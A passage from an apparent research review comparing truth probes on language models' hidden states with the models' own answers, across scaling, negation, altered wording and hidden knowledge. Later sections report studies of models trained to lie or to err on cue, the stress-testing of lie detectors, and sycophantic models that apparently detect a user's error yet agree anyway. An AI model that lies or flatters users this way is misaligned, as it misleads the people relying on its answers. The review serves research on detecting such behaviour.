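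For two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the gap depended almost entirely on the subject. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the probe was more accurate than the model's answers by 21.3 points for Qwen and 19.6 for Llama. On school-level science questions and the science and technology part of MMLU, the probe was ahead by at most 0.2 points, so models of this size have almost no gap left to close on ordinary exam knowledge.

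These two models are too similar in size to show a trend, but Park and colleagues report that the gap on truthfulness tasks is consistent across model families and sizes. They take this as a sign of a structural limitation. If they are right, making models larger won't be enough to close the gap.

The gap may persist for a simpler reason. One of the benchmarks, BBQ, tests for social bias, and the correct answer to about half of its questions is "undetermined", meaning that the text doesn't settle the matter. Llama chose that option only 13% to 27% of the time, while the probe chose it 38% to 51% of the time. The probe's training labels reflect how often "undetermined" is correct, so some of its advantage may come from information about the test rather than from information that Llama contains but doesn't use in its answers. Making the model larger would not supply that information about the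 test.

The task also differs from judging a single statement. The model sees all the options together, so it can choose the best without deciding whether any is true. It must also link its choice to a symbol, and it can get the symbol wrong even when the choice is right, as in the reversed letters of Villuri and colleagues.

### Gods and heroes in 18 models

In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) compared linear probes with the models' own answers for 18 open models with 1.2 to 34 billion parameters. They chose 27 roles from folklore, such as the sun god, and listed who fills each role in ten cultures. The probe predicted which culture a name came from, using the hidden states over that name in a sentence of the form "[name] embodies the role of [description]". To test the output, the researchers gave the model a culture and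 a role and asked for the name.

On average, the probes were right 79% of the time and the models' free answers 26% of the time. Larger models had smaller gaps in every family with more than one model, but the gap was never less than 26 points. The researchers conclude that the models represent the cultures but fail when expressing them.

The two tasks are too different to support this. The probe is given a name and only has to classify it, whereas the model has to recall the name. Someone might recognize "Väinämöinen" as Finnish without being able to name any Finnish hero. The spelling of the names also helps the probe, since a classifier that saw only letter sequences was right 60% of the time. The answer key is occasionally debatable too. It gives Thor as the supreme sky god of the Norse, so "Odin" would count as wrong.

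Chelombitko and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which the model chose the right name from the ten that fill the same role in different cultures. Chance is then 10% for both the probe and the model. The table shows the smallest and largest model in each family, with accuracy in per cent and gaps in percentage points:

| Model | Probe | Choice of ten | Free answer | Probe minus free answer | Probe minus choice |
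|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79 | 20 | 9 | 70 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88 | 74 | 25 | 63 | 14 |
| Gemma-4 E2B | 61 | 41 | 27 | 34 | 20 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 69 | 95 | 43 | 26 | −26 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 83 | 52 | 20 | 63 | 31 |
| Phi-4 14B | 86 | 86 | 31 | 55 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 75 | 40 | 12 | 63 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80 | 67 | 24 | 56 | 13 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 88 | 95 | 35 | 53 | −7 |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 83 | 93 | 38 | 45 | −10 |
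| Yi-1.5 6B | 77 | 42 | 13 | 64 | 35 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 83 | 83 | 26 | 57 | 0 |

When models choose from ten options, the gap shrinks much faster as they grow. The output beat the probe in five of the 18 models and tied with it in two. So the finding that the gap closes in no model family applies only to free answers. In the larger models, the remaining gap comes mostly from the difficulty of recalling a name, which the probe never had to do.

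Some of the gap in small models may also come from the format. Only 4% of the 1B Llama's answers were letters, so its 20% is a poor measure of its knowledge of mythology. Whether the gap narrows with size in Qwen3.6 depends on how one counts parameters. The 35B model uses only 3 billion parameters per token, and by that count it is the smaller of the two, so the gap would be wider in the larger model.

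Even the fairer comparison is quite different from judging whether statements are true, because the probe learned only where a name came from, not whether it was right for its role.

### The claim that the gap widens

*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) predicts the opposite. It suggests that larger models do more computation beyond what they need for the next token, so their text reflects their hidden states less faithfully, and it cites evidence that larger models' written reasoning can be less faithful to their internal reasoning. However, that evidence is about explanations, and a model can explain itself badly while still giving good true/false answers.

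Their detector is a small neural network with millions of weights that reads a middle layer and predicts whether the model's own answer to a question will be correct. To test the effect of size, they applied it to Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. As model size increased, the detector's AUROC stayed about the same on WebQuestions, a set of questions about people, places and things, and rose on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They conclude that the results support their hypothesis.

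But they report only the detector's AUROC at the three sizes. As it rises, the gap could widen, narrow or stay the same, depending on how much the output's own confidence improves. They compared the detector with an output measure, semantic entropy, at only one size in each family. Semantic entropy measures how far repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning. On TriviaQA with the 7B model, the detector's AUROC was 0.94 when it also read the answer, compared with 0.78 for semantic entropy. Running semantic entropy on the 14B and 32B models would test the claim directly.

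Their other measure of improvement is the area under the rejection-accuracy curve. To compute it, one discards the answers that the detector scores as least reliable, records the model's accuracy on the rest, and averages over all cut-offs. On MMLU-Pro, this area was 12.7 points larger for the 32B model than for the 7B model. However, the area depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the detector. If the detector's scores were random, discarding answers would not change the accuracy of the rest, and the area would equal the model's overall accuracy. A larger model that was 13 points more accurate would therefore have an area about 13 points larger even with a useless detector.

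The largest of the three models is also less than five times the size of the smallest, and Wu and Wei found that trends estimated over that range were still unstable. Bhatnagar and colleagues have shown that their detector works on larger models, but it is still a conjecture that the gap widens as models grow.

### Which models researchers have measured

Researchers have tested truth probes on a much wider range of models than they have used to compare probes with outputs. Wu and Wei's main results cover base models (those without instruction training) from 0.5B to 72B parameters. They also ran the last-token probe on the instruction-tuned versions of all seven Qwen2.5 sizes. With 100,000 labels, the probe's error was 13% to 40% lower on these versions than on the base models, and it fell slightly faster with size. In OLMo-3, further training after the base stage cut the error by about 14%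 at both sizes, to 0.096 at 7B and 0.062 at 32B.

The amount of pre-training matters too. The probe's error on the 7B OLMo-3 was 0.286 after 10,000 steps and 0.151 at the end of the first stage. Two models of the same size can therefore differ more in probe error than two models of neighbouring sizes in one family.

Further training may improve the output as well. In the spelling experiments, the six models with such training gave answers that were 62% accurate on average, compared with 52% for the ten base models, even though the six were slightly smaller on average. All six came from two families, so the difference may have another cause. Still, comparing a small base model with a large instruction-tuned one could easily make an effect of training look like an effect of size.

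The comparisons that measure both probes and output probabilities at several model sizes only go up to about 35 billion parameters, and they test logic, spelling and mythology. Marks and Tegmark tested LLaMA-2 on simple factual statements at three sizes up to 70 billion parameters, but published the accuracy of the outputs only in charts.

Outside researchers can't probe the most capable closed models, because a probe needs hidden states and the companies' online interfaces return only text and sometimes token probabilities. The developers could compare probes with output probabilities. Wei works at one of them, Anthropic, but the scaling laws he published with Wu cover only open models.

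## Does the advantage hold on statements unlike the training data?

Truth probes remain accurate on some new kinds of statement and fail on others, sometimes after a change as small as inserting the word "not". It is less clear whether they remain more accurate than the model's own output probabilities, because most studies of how probes generalize scored only the probes.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and contrast-consistent search (CCS). The experiments used LLaMA 30b, according to the online summary *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, and both methods failed to generalize "in very basic ways". Azaria and Mitchell's classifier failed a test on negation. According to *Truth is Universal*, Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training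 data but not elsewhere.

They also argue that even if language models do have beliefs, these methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons. For example, labels can't distinguish truth from anything that always accompanies it in the training data, as common belief does in Marks and Tegmark's statements.

Negated statements can expose a probe that tracks whether the subject and the rest of the sentence are associated, since "giant anteater" and "mammal" are associated with or without "not". They can't show whether a probe tracks truth or common belief, because people also believe true negations such as "The giant anteater is not a fish". Testing for that requires popular misconceptions or obscure truths. Servedio and colleagues' classifier scored close to chance on TruthfulQA's misconceptions, but it did about as badly on questions about encyclopedia articles, so common belief may not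 be the reason.

### One direction for truth and one that flips

*Truth is Universal*, by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, offers an explanation for the failure on negations and a way to repair it. It describes the activation for a statement as approximately

μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for that dataset, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P points from false to true among affirmative statements and from true to false among negated ones.

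Negating a statement changes the sign of both τ and p, so the t_G term flips and the t_P term stays the same. In this respect, t_P behaves like the association between city and country in Marks and Tegmark's account. The table gives an example with a city in India, assuming t_G has length 1 and is perpendicular to t_P. The last two columns show the scores from a probe trained only on affirmative statements, which therefore points along t_G + t_P.

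| Statement | Activation minus μ | Score along t_G | Affirmative probe, t_P of length 1 | Affirmative probe, t_P of length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal is in India (true) | t_G + t_P | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Bhopal is in Canada (false) | −t_G − t_P | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Bhopal is not in India (false) | −t_G + t_P | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Bhopal is not in Canada (true) | t_G − t_P | 1 | 0 | −3 |

If the two vectors are equally long, the affirmative probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks the false ones above the true ones.

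Bürger and his co-workers estimated the two vectors by least squares, using equal numbers of statements from each of six topics, and tested them on a topic they had left out. In LLaMA3-8B, t_G had an AUROC close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements, while t_P's was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. They found no third direction of comparable importance when they added German translations or statements containing "and" or "or".

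They also found features of the kind that worried Levinstein and Herrmann. After they removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but a probe trained on statements about cities and their negations failed on other topics. Some feature of the activations evidently correlates with truth only for statements about cities, and a probe trained only on those statements may rely on it.

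### How well the repaired probe transfers

The classifier in *Truth is Universal* finds t_G first. It then finds a second direction for whether a statement is negated, because negated statements need a slightly different threshold, and fits a logistic regression to these two readings. The researchers compared it with other probes, all trained on simple statements and their negations. Average accuracy on LLaMA3-8B, in per cent:

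| Test | New classifier | Logistic regression | Mass-mean | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen topic | 94 | 95 | 92 | 85 |
| "Larger than" | 98 | 90 | – | – |
| "Smaller than" | 99 | 92 | – | – |
| Replies in role-play | 94 | 79 | 91 | 73 |

On an unseen topic, separating the two directions made no real difference, because ordinary logistic regression also learned from both kinds of statement. The separation helped more on the number comparisons and the role-play. Logistic regression's results also varied a lot with the random choice of training statements, with a standard deviation of 15 points on "larger than".

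The role-play test put the model in roles such as an estate agent selling a house with or without termites, and recorded what it told the buyer. One of the researchers sorted 208 replies by hand. The classifier's 94% accuracy is for the 104 replies that were clearly honest or clearly lies; on 18 ambiguous lies, its accuracy was only 59%. The model mostly lied when the prompt gave it a reason to, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting that reason instead of the lie. To check this, the researchers tested the classifier on honest replies to prompts with an incentive to lie. It averaged 82% accuracy, but there were only six such replies.

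Many of the remaining errors came from the threshold. The classifier got about 200 of the 1,496 city statements wrong, all of them false statements that it labeled true, even though t_G perfectly separated true from false city statements. A transferred probe can therefore have a misplaced threshold, just as the model's output probabilities can, and its accuracy may understate how well it ranks unfamiliar statements.

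*Truth is Universal* compares probes only with one another, so it can't show whether LLaMA3-8B's own answers would have been as accurate as the probes on the unseen topics or the number comparisons.

### The choice of layer decides whether negation works

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of a similar model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which *Truth is Universal* examined, each explained about a third. By layer 16, t_G explained more and t_P's share was shrinking. They conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how models represent truth.

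A researcher who chose a layer by held-out accuracy alone could pick one where the probe fails on negated statements. A probe trained on affirmative city statements was almost perfect on held-out statements of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, however, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, as in the last column of the table of Indian and Canadian examples. In the middle layers it classified negated statements well, although it had not been trained on any.

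### Altered wording, with both sides measured

Haller and colleagues scored probes and P(True) on the same unusual text, so the two methods can be compared directly. They used Azaria and Mitchell's statements and question-answer pairs from MMLU, TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, whose questions often require some reasoning. They altered the text with one to five typos, stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters, negation, machine translation into French and Spanish, or the inverted word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda.

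They trained new probes on each altered set, so the results show whether the hidden states still separate true from false statements when a probe is trained on labelled examples of text altered in the same way. The results don't show whether a probe trained on clean text would still work on text with typos. Unlike the probes, P(True) had only the six examples in its prompt.

To measure how unusual a text of N tokens was, they used its perplexity,

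exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(tᵢ | earlier tokens)).

A perplexity of 10 means that the tokens' geometric mean probability was 1/10. For OLMo, whose training data is public, higher perplexity was associated with fewer occurrences of the statements' six-token sequences in that data (correlation −0.69).

Haller and colleagues then fitted a line to AUROC against average perplexity. A slope of 0 would mean that unusual wording does no harm, and a steeper negative slope means that AUROC falls faster. They call the slopes standardized, but with a single predictor a fully standardized slope can't be below −1, and some of theirs are, so the units are unclear. Within one model and dataset the perplexities are the same for both measures, so it is still possible to see which falls faster. Each cell gives the slope for the linear probe, then for P(True):

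| Model | Azaria and Mitchell | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 / −0.71 | −0.64 / −1.29 | −0.77 / −0.79 | −1.13 / −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 / −0.64 | −0.42 / −1.25 | −0.87 / −0.78 | −1.89 / −1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 / −0.37 | −2.14 / −1.36 | −1.42 / −0.73 | −3.35 / −0.92 |
| OLMo-2 7B | −0.69 / −0.70 | −0.47 / −1.20 | −0.68 / −0.76 | −1.39 / −1.46 |
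| OLMo-2 13B | −0.69 / −0.70 | −0.52 / −0.58 | −0.56 / −0.43 | −1.20 / −1.08 |

Both measures get worse in all 20 comparisons. P(True) falls faster in 13 of them, which favours the probe, but many of the differences are within the margin of error. The 70B Llama is the clearest exception. Its probe falls faster than P(True) on all four datasets, with slopes of −0.98 ± 0.26 for the probe and −0.37 ± 0.05 for P(True) on Azaria and Mitchell's statements. On clean text, the probe's lead for the 8B model is 0.04 or less. If the lead is as small for the 70B model, strange wording could remove or reverse it. The scores after each alteration appear only in charts, so the size of any reversal is uncertain.

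The other five models are harder to interpret. For Gemma-3 4B, the linear probe's slopes are exactly zero on all four datasets, with zero error. A working probe would be unlikely to get the same score on clean English, typos and French, so this one probably failed to train. The 12B Gemma has the same problem on three datasets. The 1B Llama started with an AUROC of only 0.59, so its score had little room to fall, and Haller and colleagues left it out of their comparison of sizes. In both versions of the older OLMo 7B, P(True)'s score falls more slowly than the probe's on every dataset, which could reflect either robustness or a low starting point.

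The result is clearer for negation. Negating Azaria and Mitchell's statements had no effect on the retrained probes for Llama 3.1 8B, but P(True) dropped noticeably. Perplexity did not change, so the negated statements were no more unusual for the model. Levinstein and Herrmann's probe therefore seems to have failed because of what it learned, not because of the hidden states. The probe's lead grows on negated statements if its training examples include some with "not", but otherwise its accuracy may fall below chance.

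Translating the statements into French and Spanish lowered the AUROC sharply without raising perplexity. In *Truth is Universal*, by contrast, probes trained only on English lost just a few percentage points on German. The German test was smaller, with 50 statements from each dataset, and a native speaker checked every translation. A machine translation model produced the French and Spanish statements, so mistranslated names or facts could account for part of the drop.

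The alterations can also change what a statement claims. A few typos in the name of a small town may produce the name of a different town or of no town at all, and then neither a person nor a model could judge the statement. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their alterations are unnatural, and say that unusual but meaningful paraphrases would be a better test if one could generate them reliably. The evidence from typos and punctuation therefore does not fully support their conclusion that models have "shallow" knowledge.

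They also tested individual subjects, using a non-linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B. High-school world history had a slope of −2.04 and sociology −0.57, which they take as a sign that models learn some subjects more robustly. But the five MMLU subjects with the steepest slopes (three kinds of history, professional medicine and professional law) are also the five with the longest questions, so length may matter more than subject. Restricting the test to questions the model answered correctly didn't make either measure more robust.

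### Harder statements and explicit questions

Probes can do badly on unusual content even when the wording is plain. Poulis and colleagues kept to cities and countries but made the statements harder to check, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on single cities worked on negations and on pairs joined by "and", but did much worse on counting. Training on counts over two cities didn't help, since that probe had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained some information that the transferred probe missed.

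Even that probe scored well below the near-perfect results for two cities, and the drop appeared as soon as a list had three cities. A statement about two cities needs no real counting, because the model can check each city separately. In arithmetic, a probe trained on sums with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on sums with three. Length might explain some of the drop, since the harder statements were also longer.

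Poulis and colleagues did not measure the models' answers, so these failures don't show that the output would have done better. But on such tasks a model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, an option that a probe on the bare statement lacks. Villuri and colleagues' smallest model did this when it matched its probe.

Asking the model whether a statement is correct also changes the truth direction a probe finds. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with prompts that put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the directions for bare statements and question prompts were almost perpendicular in the early and middle layers, although differently worded questions gave similar directions. A probe trained on bare statements lost much of its accuracy at certain layers when applied to the question prompts.

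This change required the final "Answer:". When the researchers removed it and kept the question, the directions stayed close to those for bare statements. An unrelated opening sentence followed by "Answer:" also changed the directions, though less. This fits Marks and Tegmark's suggestion that the model evaluates a statement at the statement's end and prepares an answer later. Probes on the bare statement and at "Answer:" may be measuring different stages of that process.

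Reading the probe at the later stage, after a question, sometimes improved transfer. At layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts without a question and 1.0 with one. For two-step arithmetic, transfer was weak without a question and reached 0.96 with one. In the two Gemma models, the improvement was instead in transfer from counting to simple facts. A probe that reads the same prompt at the same point as the output margin makes the comparison fairer, and on this evidence it may also be the better probe.

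### When a passage comes before the statement

In practice, models often judge a claim alongside a document. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how such a passage rotates what they call a truth vector. They instructed four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute a statement, and subtracted the activation just before the false completion from the one just before the true completion. With v for this vector without a passage and v′ for the vector with one, the angle between them is

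θ = arccos(v′·v / (|v′| |v|)).

If the vector separating true from false statements turns by 60 degrees without changing length, a probe fixed in the old direction measures only half of the separation, because cos 60° = 0.5. The vectors with and without a passage were roughly perpendicular in early layers and most closely aligned in the middle layers, but never completely. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned turned the vector more than passages that agreed with it. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, contradictory passages turned it 13 to 22 degrees more than irrelevant text did.

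These angles are less informative about truth than the name suggests. Both vectors in each comparison concern the same statement, so a wrong label would reverse both and leave the angle between them unchanged. Even random labels would give the same angles. The angles measure how a passage changes the difference between supporting a statement and refuting it, regardless of whether the statement is true. Adarsh and colleagues also found only weak correlations between the angle and changes in the model's probabilities for "True" and "False", so the angle is a poor guide to how the gap changes.

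According to Poulis and colleagues, *Truth-Value Judgment in Language Models* (2025) found that adding a premise before a statement can shift a probe's judgment of it. A relevant premise can be a good reason to judge a statement differently, so the shift isn't necessarily a fault.

### Other tasks, and a model's own errors and lies

How far a probe transfers also depends on the model and the variety of the training data. According to Adarsh and colleagues' summary, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions in more capable models, and probes trained on factual statements also worked on questions about a supplied passage and on summaries. Transfer was strong across simple logical changes to a statement but weaker on MMLU and TriviaQA. Poulis and colleagues attribute the weaker transfer partly to the difficulty of those datasets. They also cite *On the Universal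 Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), in which probes trained on one task failed on others but improved after training on more than 40 datasets. These findings don't show how well the models' own output probabilities would have done in the same tests.

Detectors that predict whether a model's answer is correct have the same limitation. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) studied such detectors, and Haller and colleagues report that the detectors generally failed to transfer between datasets and tasks, though they could transfer between tasks that require similar skills. A detector trained on trivia may therefore need new labels before anyone can rely on it for arithmetic, whereas P(True) can be applied to a new task with no labels or just a few examples.

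Deliberate falsehoods are an even harder test. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes on 8,916 responses they collected from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came under the same character prompt. Using the same prompt for both prevents a probe from succeeding by recognizing a situation in which lies are likely, as it could in the earlier role-play test.

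Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested activation probes and a classifier based on the model's output probabilities. When prompts asked 31 open models to lie, both kinds of detector worked better on the more capable models. Cooney then trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed, and every detector based on activations or output probabilities became much less accurate. Among these, an activation probe designed around follow-up questions kept the most signal. Only a judge that reads the model's written reasoning remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. However, Cooney had used that same reasoning to verify the models' hidden beliefs, which partly explains the judge's success.

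## Does a more accurate probe show that the model knows something it does not say?

Suppose a probe classifies "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as false, but the model answers TRUE. The model may have computed that the statement is false but answered TRUE for another reason, such as a tendency to agree with the user. It may also have computed this, but the result had too little influence on the answer. Or it may never have computed it, and the probe gets the answer by combining pieces of information that the model represents but doesn't combine itself.

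The probe's accuracy is compatible with all three explanations.

A linear probe cannot always work out by itself whether two stored values match. Suppose the model stores a number c, which is 1 for an American city and −1 for a Canadian one, and a number s, which is 1 if the statement names the United States and −1 if it names Canada. The statement is true when c and s are equal. A linear probe computes w₁c + w₂s + b. Its scores for the two kinds of true statement, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2b, and so do its scores for the two kinds of false statement. No choice of w₁, w₂ and b can therefore make both true scores positive and both false scores negative. If a linear probe gets such statements right, the model must have compared the countries itself. Azaria and Mitchell's probe is a neural network, which could have made the comparison on its own. A linear probe can still add up separate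 hints, such as how plausible a claim sounds and how its words are spelled, even if the model never does.

### Hidden knowledge as a difference in ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the claim that models know more than they say into a definition. They measure knowledge of a fact by how well a score S ranks possible answers to a question about it:

K = (correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer has the higher S) / (all correct-incorrect pairs).

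A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some score computed from its internals has a higher average K than every score computed from its output probabilities, by a statistically significant margin.

K resembles an AUROC calculated separately for each question. A classifier that only recognizes hard questions can have a good AUROC when answers to different questions are pooled, but that ability doesn't help it rank answers to the same question.

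In one of the paper's examples, Gemma-2 9B, an open Google model, is asked "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine of the same name.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
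| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 = 0.375 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 8/8 = 1 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. By probability, "Volvo" ranks above every incorrect answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none. By P(True), "Volvo Buses" ranks above three incorrect answers and ties with "BMW Group", which doesn't count as ranking above it, while "Volvo" ranks above two. The probe ranks the correct answer higher in all eight pairs.

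A perfect K is less impressive here than it looks. The probe scores every answer below 0.5, so as a true/false classifier it would label both correct answers false. Ranking answers that share a word with the question above those that don't would also get all eight pairs right.

### How large the difference is, and what could explain it

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and unambiguous. Each model answered each question 1,000 times with random sampling and once by always choosing the most probable next token. For 64% of the questions, none of these answers matched the official one, so the researchers added it. Qwen2.5 14B, a larger model from another family, marked the answers. From a hand check of 1,080 answers,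 the researchers estimated that its marking was over 99% accurate. They trained the probe, a logistic regression, on one correct and one incorrect answer to each of 2,000 other questions.

The probe had a higher average K than any of the output scores in all 12 combinations of model and relation. P(True) was the best output score every time, ahead of the answer's probability, with or without a correction for length. The probe's lead over the best output score averaged 57% for Gemma, 14% for Llama, and 40% across the three models.

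These percentages are relative to the best output score. If that score had a K of 0.60, a probe with a 14% lead would have a K of 0.68, which is 8 percentage points higher. Since K can't exceed 1, a 57% lead is possible only where the best output score is 0.64 or lower. The paper shows the underlying values only in charts, so its percentages can't be compared with the percentage-point gaps in other studies.

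Villuri and colleagues argue that models' free-form answers can't establish hidden knowledge, because length, format and other visible features may predict correctness as well as a probe does. The probe in *Inside-Out* may have used such features. Its correct training answers all matched the official wording, while its incorrect ones were sampled at a high temperature, which tends to produce odder text. A classifier trained only on the text of the questions and answers would show how much this matters. Words shared between question and answer can't explain the whole result, because the probe also beat the model's output probabilities on questions about authors and record labels, whose names seldom appear in the question.

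The probe also had labels for 2,000 questions, while P(True) had none. P(True) relied on a single prompt with lettered options, which some models mix up. When Kapoor and colleagues trained a model's output and a probe on the same labels, the output did better than the probe on written answers.

The definition itself raises a further problem. It compares the probe with every score that uses output probabilities, and the full list of these probabilities contains much more than the three scores extract. For any two tokens i and j,

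log P(i) − log P(j) = (u(i) − u(j))·h,

where u(i) and u(j) are their unembedding weights and h is the last hidden state after rescaling. A vocabulary has far more tokens than h has entries, so someone with all the probabilities could normally solve for h and apply any last-layer probe to it. Taken literally, the definition counts such a probe as an output score. *Inside-Out* therefore shows that a probe beats the usual ways of reading the output, but not that the output probabilities lack the information.

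### Answers that a model recognizes but never writes

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the official answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never written it. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which required that no sampled answer be correct in any wording and that the official answer have a probability below 1%.

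A probe that had learned only to detect probable answers would have ranked these official answers near the bottom. Its correct training examples were the models' most probable answers, so any bias from training should have worked against answers the models never wrote. The result is good evidence that hidden states contain information about correctness beyond the answer's probability.

But the probe only had to recognize "Volvo Buses" when given it, whereas the model had to produce it. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The models' most probable answers were right 21.2% of the time on average, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Adding the official answer to the samples raised it to 32.0%. The test didn't include choosing answers by P(True), so we don't know whether the 2.5-point gain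 requires hidden states.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a later study with several of the same researchers, distinguishes facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but can't recall. It reports that frontier models have stored nearly all the facts in its benchmark but still often fail to recall them. When the models could think before answering, they recalled a substantial fraction of the facts they had missed. They did this without a trained probe that could have supplied the answers, so the result supports the view that models hold information their immediate answers don't use. It also means that some supposedly hidden knowledge can appear in the output if the model has more time.

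### Models trained to give wrong answers on cue

If a model gets a question wrong, it may not know the answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, avoided this ambiguity by training models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, for 96 models in total.

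Bob's errors follow a rule. In the hemisphere dataset, he thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of the prime meridian. In the addition dataset, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

The researchers trained linear probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either. Bob's prompts show which it learned, because a probe that detects the output will be wrong there whenever Bob is.

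They scored the probes by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUROC of a last-layer probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a last-layer probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts. A PGR of 0 means the probe predicts the truth no better than Bob's answers do, and a PGR of 1 means it works as well as if the model were answering for Alice.

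The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs, with a PGR of 89% for the move from Alice to Bob. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The PGR was then 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. It was 92% on hemispheres and on the sentiment of reviews, 81% on addition and 40% on science questions. On capitals and authors, the floor and ceiling were almost equal, so the PGR means little. Contrast-consistent search, whose main attraction is that it learns from unlabelled data, recovered 54% of the gap, but only 15% when trained on all the prompts together.

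The results again depended on the layer. Probes in the middle layers mostly kept tracking the truth, while those in later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues therefore propose using the earliest layer whose AUROC exceeds chance (0.5) by at least 95% of the best layer's margin, measured on the kind of prompt used for training. Choosing the layer this way requires no examples of the model being wrong.

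A probe trained on correct answers in Bob's own prompts had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. Almost all the information about the right answer was still present while the model gave the wrong one.

These experiments show that a model can hold the right answer while giving a wrong one, but the situation is artificial. Training on Alice's prompts explicitly taught each model the correct answers, and an ordinary model that gives a wrong answer has had no such training. Most of the fine-tuning also used LoRA, which changes a model only slightly. After full fine-tuning, the best method's PGR in the harder test was 69%, compared with 76% for LoRA on the same models. The models also aren't necessarily concealing anything. Several datasets ask what Bob *thinks*, as in "Does Bob think that Lima is in the Northern hemisphere?", so the output accurately reports Bob's opinion.

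### Agreeing with a user's false claim

Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users even when the users are wrong, is a more natural case in which a model may have information that contradicts its answer. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, considers two explanations. A model might agree without distinguishing the user's true claims from the false ones, or it might detect the error and agree anyway. Pandey defends the second explanation.

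The study covers twelve open models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey ranked each model's attention heads, the components of a layer that move information between tokens, by how much their output differed between true and false statements, and again by how much it differed between users' correct and incorrect claims. Across the models, the two rankings shared 40% to 87% of their top heads, with a median of 67%. In Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, they shared 57 of the top 72, compared with about one expected by chance.

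Several controls make a coincidence unlikely:

- The two rankings used different trivia questions, so shared names or facts can't explain the overlap.
- Tasks about sentiment and topic shared top heads at 4 to 7 times the chance rate, compared with 12 to 25 times for tasks about correctness.
- Random heads with outputs of the same size did not have the same effect on the models' behaviour.
- When users gave opinions on matters with no right answer, many of the same heads responded, but in a direction almost perpendicular to the one for factual errors.

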